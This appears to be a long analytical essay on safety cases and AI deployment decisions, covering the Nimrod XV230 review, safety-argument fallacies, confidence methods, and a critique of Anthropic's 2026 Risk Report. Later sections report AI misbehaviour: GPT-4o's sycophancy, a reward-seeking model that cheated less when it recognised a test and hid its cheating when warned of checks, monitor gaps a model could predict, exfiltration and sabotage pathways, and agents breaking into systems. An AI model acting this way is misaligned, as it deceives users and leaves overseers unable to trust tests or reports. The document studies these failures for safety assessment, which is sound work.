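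| Undercutting doubt | Unless users succeed with outside tools, repeated attempts or other kinds of request | Open: the test did not cover these |
| Undercutting doubt | Unless the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual | Open: nobody checked |
| Evidence | 2,000 requests from 80 templates, with no usable answer | Available |
| Undermining doubt | But the graders may have overlooked a usable answer | Eliminated: biologists reread every answer |
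| Undermining doubt | But the red team may have tested a different version | Eliminated: the versions match |

The map shows that "ruled out" was too strong, since three doubts about biological weapons are still open. It also shows that the word "so" relied on an unstated rule that nobody would defend in writing. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would add a side-claim to that rule that the model has no other failure that could cause this much harm. The side-claim would be unsupported for the same two reasons.

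The developer has eliminated two of the seven doubts, and better testing for pathogens could eliminate three more, bringing the score to 5|7. By the reviewers' earlier estimates, this would raise the probability that the model is safe only from 59% to 67%, even though the argument would look nearly finished. The developer should therefore next test for something other than pathogens.

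## Whether structured safety arguments prevent the error in practice

The map of the pathogen developer's argument shows five open doubts, but the developer can still release the model. Someone has to read the map and be willing to act on it. In 2004 a manufacturer handed over a safety case for a type of British military aircraft that left many hazards open. The people responsible for the aircraft approved the safety case, and one of the open hazards led to a fire that destroyed one of the aircraft two years later.

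### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, found that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the fuselage. The duct dated from about 1969, and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989.

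Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both, so the two figures cannot be added together.

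At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

The fatal hazard was already on the list, so a longer list would not have helped. Nobody had eliminated it, and the people who signed the safety case did not check whether anyone had.

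Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism, among them two heads of the military's logistics organisation, which was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. He also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

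Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The refuelling equipment that probably supplied the fuel had been in place for only about 15 of those years. By the rule of three, 15 years without a loss rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one loss every five years across the fleet. Crews had also been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s, so the earlier years were a poor guide to the later ones. Warnings had included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

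In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. One was that people wrote them to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, which made them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases" and have the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. He also repeated a warning from Tim Kelly, who helped develop Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), about diagrams that include the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with a reference to a much less tidy hazard log. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when used properly.

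Britain's military manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod review's findings in its guide for inspectors. Inspectors therefore know what to look for, but we can't infer from this how often they find these problems.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod case because it had ended in disaster. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined more ordinary safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They collected eight public ones and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each of the three separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and agreed on a final list.

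| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list | Omission of key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them | 15 | 18 | 29 | 1 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 | 2 |

Of the 29 faults in the first row, 15 concern one bad inference that the argument used repeatedly, so the count overstates their variety. Premises in that case often failed to support the claim. For example, the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight crew training design rested on four statements, three of which were only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

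The reviewers flagged only one argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. It was in the Swiss case, and they later agreed that the reasoning was sound. By their definition, treating "we found no other hazards" as proof that none exist is a fallacy unless the author can point to a thorough enough search.

The fault closest to inferring overall safety from separate eliminations was fallacious composition, which appeared twice in the third case. Its argument was that European airspace is safe because each region is safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

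The taxonomy does not include denying the antecedent. Greenwell and colleagues left out formal fallacies because they thought such mistakes unlikely, given that a computer can check a purely deductive argument. However, engineers seldom write safety arguments in a form that a computer can check, and they often don't write down the step from "these hazards are gone" to "the system is safe". A reviewer using the taxonomy would have to recognise the mistake under another name, such as composition or omission of key evidence.

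The two reviewers agreed on little. In the first case they had only four findings in common, all of one type, and none in common among the 13 fallacies of other types. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. The researchers also used two reviewers to get a fuller list, not to measure agreement. Still, a third reviewer would probably have found more. Two of the three cases were preliminary, and the study examined only the reasoning, so it does not show that any of the systems was unsafe.

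### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, objects to safety cases for a reason similar to Haddon-Cave's. She argues that engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would prefer them to try to show that it is unsafe.

Supporters of eliminative argumentation reply that listing defeaters makes engineers do that. But Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) that listing defeaters is not enough, because engineers still have to argue that the list is complete, and some doubt about that will always remain.

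An author who wants approval can also fill the list with doubts that are easy to refute. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that people can game an audit this way when nobody records each doubt's source and the reason for dismissing it. They reviewed 46 papers, found current practice largely ad hoc, and designed a standard card for documenting each doubt. Each card records who raised the doubt and what they know about the subject, why the doubt matters, what risk remains after any fix, and when to review it again. They tried the cards on two systems but left user studies for later.

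Independent challenge is the other standard answer to confirmation bias. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but this made no difference because QinetiQ didn't read the reports. Even a diligent reviewer may miss a lot, as the two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study shared few findings. It therefore seems sensible to have at least two people read a safety case separately, and to ask each which hazards were still open when they signed.

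### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers hope to make approvals more reliable by calculating how much confidence to place in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods for NASA and tried to find a case in which each one gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was not a suitable basis for a test.

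One of Graydon and Holloway's examples is the argument that a system is safe because hazards A and B are gone, which is exactly the mistake this kind of calculation ought to catch. The method's inventors had assumed that an analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and they calculated 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85% figure.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
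|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

According to this method, an analyst who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete should still be 86% confident that the system is safe. That could be true if the missing hazards were harmless, but the argument gives no reason to think they are.

In a second method, good evidence about many hazards could mask bad evidence about one. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for eliminating one of 21 hazards strongly unfavourable, the overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. A developer using this method could therefore raise a failing score by dividing hazards that had already been dealt with into smaller ones.

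A third method rates a hazard log partly on whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom writes the log while the other checks it. Their record counts as information about competence, so the method can give the log a very high rating. A tool in Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez's *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* could have a similar weakness. It checks for missing evidence by comparing what a standard requires, such as particular skills, with what a development plan contains. This can expose gaps, but someone still has to judge the quality of the evidence. The researchers illustrate the tool with one space-software project.

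Little evidence supports the twelve methods. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that one of the methods would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none had data on whether it did. For another method, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from their ratings by about as much as a student's two ratings of the same step differed from each other. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the method, and the students' opinions may be wrong.

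Supporters could reply that a method can fail in contrived cases and still do better than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this is plausible, but they want to see studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. They also worry that people will trust a precise number more than an equally uncertain opinion expressed in words. The burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to approve a dangerous machine because of such a number.

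Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use no numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They mark a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and "uncertain" otherwise. Doubt about a side-claim makes the conclusion uncertain too. In Graydon and Holloway's first example, an analyst with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would have to mark "the system is safe" as uncertain, which is a much better answer than 86% confidence.

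The drawback is that a trivial doubt and a fatal one can produce the same verdict. Since nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, a strict assessor would mark every system uncertain. Hafver and colleagues let an assessor assume a claim if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. That could work for the claim that doctors check every letter, but I find it hard to see how anyone could monitor the claim that every hazard has been identified. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on real cases.

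### What users of eliminative argumentation report

The most detailed favourable account comes from QNX, a subsidiary of BlackBerry that makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical equipment. QNX prepared safety cases for this product six times between 2010 and 2016 and satisfied the auditors each time. It used eliminative argumentation for the 2018 certification, and Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that this uncovered more than twenty problems it had previously missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and QNX sent the certifying body 13 requests to continue while it fixed them.

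One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on any change to the code. In earlier years the company had asked whether they were following this rule. The programmers said they were, and an audit found the same. This time the company asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they had not. Some programmers said that people published the results with the first version of a change but not always with later ones. This had bothered them for a while but had never seemed serious enough to report. By asking in the same way, the company also found that it sometimes sent out its safety bulletins late and that its tests with deliberately introduced faults did not represent the random errors that happen in use.

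This is an employee's account of the company's own product. It is better than a bare endorsement because QNX had already examined the product six times by other means. But there was no control group, and a seventh examination by any method might have found new problems. Hobbs points out that ordinary audits could have found all the examples in the paper, though they had not. The benefit may also have come mostly from changing the question, which needs no diagrams. A red team could ask its own members the same question: "Can you remember a time when we did not follow the test procedure?"

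Diemert and Jeff Joyce, who are safety consultants as well as researchers, have used eliminative argumentation on real systems. With Goodenough and Weinstock, they have added a way to plan for evidence that does not exist yet. For each doubt, the person writing the argument states in advance how much confidence different combinations of evidence would justify, from low to high. In a small example about a sorting program, a code inspection and successful tests justify moderate confidence that there are no defects. A formal proof would raise the confidence to high, but none is available.

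They also applied this to part of a safety case for an air traffic control system. The example shows that engineers can write such an argument for a real system, but not that anyone made a better decision because of it. An AI developer could use the same idea by writing down, before testing, that a clean red-team run without a positive control will count as low-confidence evidence. That would make it harder to upgrade the result as a launch date approaches.

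### Doubts written by language models

If people run out of doubts too early, a language model might suggest more. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored this with two safety cases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such tools promising, but says they cover a limited range of doubts and still depend on human judgement. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), no earlier work had used language models to automate safety case review.

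The next problem is deciding which of the model's suggestions are worth pursuing. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 doubts that a language model generated about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. One of the better doubts was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the beam.

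Two safety experts rated each doubt from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa between −0.02 and 0.44, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was lowest for the "why" ratings of doubts about the cruise control. The experts gave the same rating to 42 of those 75 doubts, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%.

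Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the experts' ratings, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Here an answer is right if it matches the experts' rating of a doubt. The score doesn't measure how many of the suggested doubts point to a real weakness or how many of the real weaknesses the language model finds, which a developer would want to know. Researchers could measure the latter with a positive control, such as a safety case from which someone has secretly removed a key piece of evidence.

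Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's warning that people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as for flaws in an argument, and that a generic search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis. A team that relied on such a search could collect hundreds of machine-written doubts and mistake a long list for a complete one.

### The trial that nobody has reported

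None of these findings comes from a controlled comparison of people judging safety cases with and without one of these methods, so none shows that structured arguments, lists of defeaters or machine-generated doubts reduce the number of unsafe systems that people approve. QNX and Diemert and colleagues provide practitioners' reports. Graydon and Holloway's results are constructed counterexamples, which can show that a method sometimes fails but not how often. The experiment with 31 students tested whether a formula reproduced their opinions, and the earlier comparison of STPA, FMEA and fault trees was about finding hazards.

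Greenwell and colleagues planned an experiment that would have come close to testing this. Students and engineers would look for fallacies in a set of safety arguments, some using the taxonomy of fallacies and some without it. To test approvals, researchers would also have to ask reviewers whether they would let the system into service. They would need cases whose correct verdict they knew, such as real ones into which they had inserted a serious flaw.

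Such a trial could be moderate in size. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 30% of flawed cases with their usual method and 15% with the new one. The researchers would need about 120 independent reviews of flawed cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to include sound cases, because otherwise a method that made reviewers reject everything would get a perfect score.

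## Deciding on deployment from a list of eliminated hazards

Even after reading the pathogen developer's argument carefully, its reviewers have to decide whether to release the model. They could harm people by releasing an unsafe model, or deprive them of something useful by holding back a safe one. The worse the first mistake is compared with the second, the more confident the reviewers need to be that the model is safe before they release it.

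### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *W* the cost of releasing it if it is unsafe, and *D* the cost of delaying it if it is safe. The expected cost of release is *pW*, and the expected cost of delay is (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better choice only if *pW* is no greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/*L*, where *L* = *W*/*D*.

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is unsafe. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the reviewers should release the model only when those odds are at most 1 to 100.

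Suppose the reviewers have learned for certain that the model gives no help with pathogens. Of the original 100 models, 50 safe and 25 unsafe ones remain, so the odds that the model is unsafe are 0.5. With *L* = 100, the odds need to be 0.01, so the reviewers would need a further result that is 50 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Ruling out malicious software as well lowers the odds to 0.3, which is still 30 times too high, and all the remaining risk is in the catch-all.

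Nobody knows *L* exactly, but the reviewers can calculate the largest *L* at which the odds would still justify release. Odds of 0.5 justify release only if a wrong release is at most twice as bad as a needless delay, and few people would say that about a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The 95% confidence requirement in the earlier example corresponds to an *L* of 19.

A single *L* treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose instead that help with pathogens is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless delay, malicious software 10 times and an unlisted failure 50 times on average. If one needless delay counts as one unit of harm, releasing all of the original 100 models would cause 25 × 1,000 + 10 × 10 + 15 × 50 = 25,850 units, while delaying them all would cause 50. Once the reviewers cross out the models that help with pathogens, releasing the rest would cause 850 units, and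 delaying them would still cause 50. Release is now 17 times as harmful as delay, down from 517 times. It is still the wrong decision, although the improvement is far larger than the rise from 50% to 67% suggests.

The reviewers may also have a third option, a small trial. Suppose it would bring a tenth of the benefits of full release and risk a five-hundredth of the harm. For the trial, *L* falls from 100 to 2, and odds of 0.5 are just good enough. This works for failures whose harm grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but not for a pathogen protocol, which a single user could misuse, or for a model that people can download and keep.

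The developer and the public will often disagree about *L*, because the developer bears much of the cost of a delay and the public bears most of the harm. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its *L* is 10 when the public's is 100, so it will accept odds of harm ten times as high. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to choose *L*.

### Zero-risk bias

Even people who accept the rule may give an elimination too much credit, because they tend to overvalue removing one risk completely, which psychologists call zero-risk bias. In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two plans prevented six cases in total. The third prevented only five, including all four at the second site, and 42% ranked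 it above at least one of the better plans.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment* (1982), comes even closer to a safety argument. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told one group that a disease would infect 20% of the population and that a vaccine protected half of those who took it. They told another group that the disease had two strains, each of which would infect 10%, and that the vaccine protected completely against one strain but not at all against the other. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 40% of the first group said they would take the vaccine, compared with 57% of the second.

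A developer with time for one repair faces a similar choice. Halving the chance that a model helps with pathogens would make 12.5 of the 100 models safe, on average, while completely removing help with malicious software would make 10 safe. The first repair does more, but only the second lets the developer say in a release memo that it has eliminated a hazard.

Preferring to eliminate a hazard completely can be rational. A hazard that is really gone no longer needs monitoring, and people living near the smaller waste site might reasonably value a complete cleanup. The evidence also consists of answers to hypothetical questions, so it shows a tendency but not how strongly that tendency influences people who approve AI models.

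### What developers explained in 2025

To apply the decision rule, reviewers need to know how a test result changes the odds. In 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* found that companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

OpenAI, for example, gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was close to its ceiling, and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

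Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could have been less capable and still dangerous.

The companies' reasoning may sometimes have been better than what they published. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company gave no threshold. Companies could also address the complaint with little effort by saying how they interpreted each result and what would change their minds.

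*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that most companies published results from before they added safeguards or from afterwards, but not both. Readers need the later results to judge whether the safeguards work, and the earlier ones to judge how much harm would follow if somebody got past them.

Bowen and colleagues measured four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how often they complied with realistic dangerous requests, to show why both matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two look equally risky. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied with fewer than 15% of requests.

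The researchers set the limits at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as an illustration. By those limits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be safe even with wider access, while OpenAI would need to secure o1 against theft and retraining. If the knowledge limit had been 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been in the same group as o1. A developer that reports a score below a threshold therefore has to justify the threshold as well as the score.

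### The April 2025 GPT-4o release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

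The update had passed OpenAI's existing checks. It scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

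The trial with users was weaker evidence than it appeared. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model would probably have done well in the trial too. The result may even have been slight evidence of sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that the sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, the trial rewarded the same thing as the training.

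OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were already studying it, but nobody had put it on the list of things to check before release. The list also hadn't kept up with how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI said one of its main lessons was how many people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. The second promise matters more, because it lets a tester's concern block a release before anyone has built a test for the problem.

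### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a much fuller argument in a 186-page report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. The section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and did not plan to release Model 2. But Anthropic's staff use Model 2, so the report is also an argument about deployment inside the company.

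Anthropic starts by listing eight pathways to catastrophe. A misaligned model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it directly. It might put backdoors in code or poison the training data of later models. It might copy itself to outside computers, run undetected on Anthropic's own, or undermine other AI developers or governments. Anthropic then makes eight numbered claims.

| Claim | Main support |
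|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far was not catastrophic and mostly served the assigned task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments, the training process and an alignment assessment |
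| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the support for claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring, and the number of attempts a model would need |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Largely claim 1 |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | The analysis of the eight pathways |
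| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of doing it unnoticed, and the lack of a motive |

Pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs in conditions so narrow that training and testing might not reveal it. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

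These definitions make claim 3 narrower than it sounds. A model that behaved badly whenever it was sure nobody was testing it could do so every day in real use and still count as context-dependent. That case falls under claim 4, which has weaker evidence. Because "severe" refers to the eight pathways, neither claim covers a catastrophe that Anthropic has not listed.

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. It has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic thinks the actual training process was unlikely to produce a model that turned bad only after release. Its alignment assessment did not find such misalignment, and it argues that the model's awareness of being tested only partly weakens that result.

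Anthropic rates the first and last grounds as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the middle two as making it "somewhat unlikely", and it concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Whether that conclusion follows depends on how independent the grounds are. A reviewer might start with a 20% probability of misalignment and think each ground is three times as probable if the misalignment is absent as if it is present. Four independent grounds would then reduce the probability to 0.3%. If one blind spot could account for all four, they count as a single ground, and the probability falls only to 7.7%.

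An experiment in the same report suggests one such blind spot. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. On one set of impossible programming tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the tasks as a test for cheating. When the instructions warned that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. It still seemed well behaved on tasks with no grader or reward, which is somewhat reassuring. But a clean test result from a model like this would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

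### What depends on claim 1

A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine oversight, for instance by planning something without revealing it in the written reasoning. Much of the report relies on inferring that a problem is absent because nobody has seen it, which is reasonable only if the models are bad at hiding things. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

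That dependence has a large effect on the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that if claim 1 is true there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.3%. If claim 1 is false, let the two figures be 10% and 90%, which gives 9%. A reviewer who is 95% sure of claim 1 should put the risk at

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 9% = 0.74%.

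About three-fifths of this comes from the 1-in-20 chance that claim 1 is false. More of the kind of evidence Anthropic already has for claim 3 would hardly change it.

Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to claim 6 in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If severe misalignment went unnoticed throughout a model, Anthropic would have been badly wrong about the model, and safeguards based on that mistake would probably fail too. Anthropic does say only "somewhat likely", which partly allows for this.

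Claim 5 is more robust because it does not require the model to be harmless. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe by most of these pathways, and that monitors would catch at least one. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it misses 50 in a row is only 7.7%. But if every attempt is unmonitored, more attempts do not make detection more likely.

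Anthropic says its monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tools and sample only part of the other traffic. It says a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of these gaps. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, so there are probably more. None of the new weaknesses was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

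### The claim that eight pathways are enough

Claim 7 is the premise usually missing from the faulty inference. It is undefended in many safety arguments, including Google DeepMind's scheming case, and Anthropic deserves credit for numbering it and giving it its own section.

Claim 7 has much weaker support than it needs, given how much depends on it. Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, arrived at these eight pathways and has an argument against each. This is an argument from elimination that also relies on the judgement of the people who made the list. Mowshowitz accepts the list as useful but denies that ruling out its entries rules out everything else. Success against the eight would be better evidence about other threats if Anthropic had not designed its defences with those eight in mind, just as a student's marks mean more on questions they have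 not seen.

The threat model concerns models that intend harm and excludes honest mistakes, an omission that may already matter. Mowshowitz argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of the damage was incidental to what they were trying to do. Such damage may not fit any of the eight pathways.

Anthropic's earlier reports dealt with this problem in other ways. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said that its general arguments were not sufficient on their own and added an analysis of each pathway. The February 2026 report had a section headed "Other pathways", which at least left room for threats it had not listed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse.

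The August report lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are real weaknesses, but each concerns an error about something Anthropic has already considered, and the list omits the possibility that Anthropic's set of pathways is incomplete.

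The final rating allows for some of that doubt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic was right to respond to the surprise this way rather than take the combined result of its arguments against each pathway at face value. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", and points out that the labels have no strict definitions, so nobody can compare the rating with 1/*L*. "Low" could mean one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, and for many values of *L* these lead to opposite decisions.

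### What outsiders found

Later events tested some of these claims. Anthropic disclosed the first three of Claude's four break-ins to real systems. Rep. Casar's office then asked, in a letter from the US Congress, whether the company could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Claim 2, about known misalignment, also predates Anthropic's review, published on 23 October, of the British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

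Outside reviewers had very different amounts of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but they cannot check whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

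METR had much more access for its assessment of automated research, another of the report's three threats. Anthropic's early warning threshold is the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company thought it had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR therefore accepted the overall conclusion but doubted one of the eliminations used to support it. Similarly, in 2025 it agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low but thought the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal.

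In November, Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2. By contrast, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios. Waiting until a hazard has been ruled out is the right default when the possible harm is severe, but it protects people only from hazards that somebody has thought to test for.

### The burden of proof

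Deployment decisions need a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that they are keeping risks below thresholds set by a regulator, and should not go ahead if they can't. The case could draw on the model's behaviour, internals and training, and on the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

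Most company frameworks began from the opposite default. The developer names a few severe hazards, tests for the abilities that would make them possible, and adds safeguards once it can no longer rule out those abilities. Karnofsky (2024) defends this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* as a way to prepare for serious risks without needlessly slowing useful work.

There is a good argument for this view while models are weak. Showing that a model lacks a general ability, such as carrying out a plan of more than a few steps, rules out many hazards at once, including some that nobody has listed, which training it to refuse one kind of request does not do. A weak model can also do less damage, so *L* is smaller and the decision rule allows higher odds. Neither point applies to harms that need little ability, as GPT-4o showed, but both were fair reasons not to demand a full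 safety case for every early chatbot.

Capability tests become less persuasive evidence of safety as models improve. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic said that one of its biology tests had reached this point with Claude Sonnet 3.7. As Stein-Perlman notes, Anthropic did not repeat the warning for Claude 4 and simply said that the models were below the threshold. By August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment, partly because its task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability. *L* also rises as models improve, because a more capable model can do more harm. If *L* goes from 10 to 1,000, the acceptable odds fall from 0.1 to 0.001, just as the main source of evidence stops being informative.

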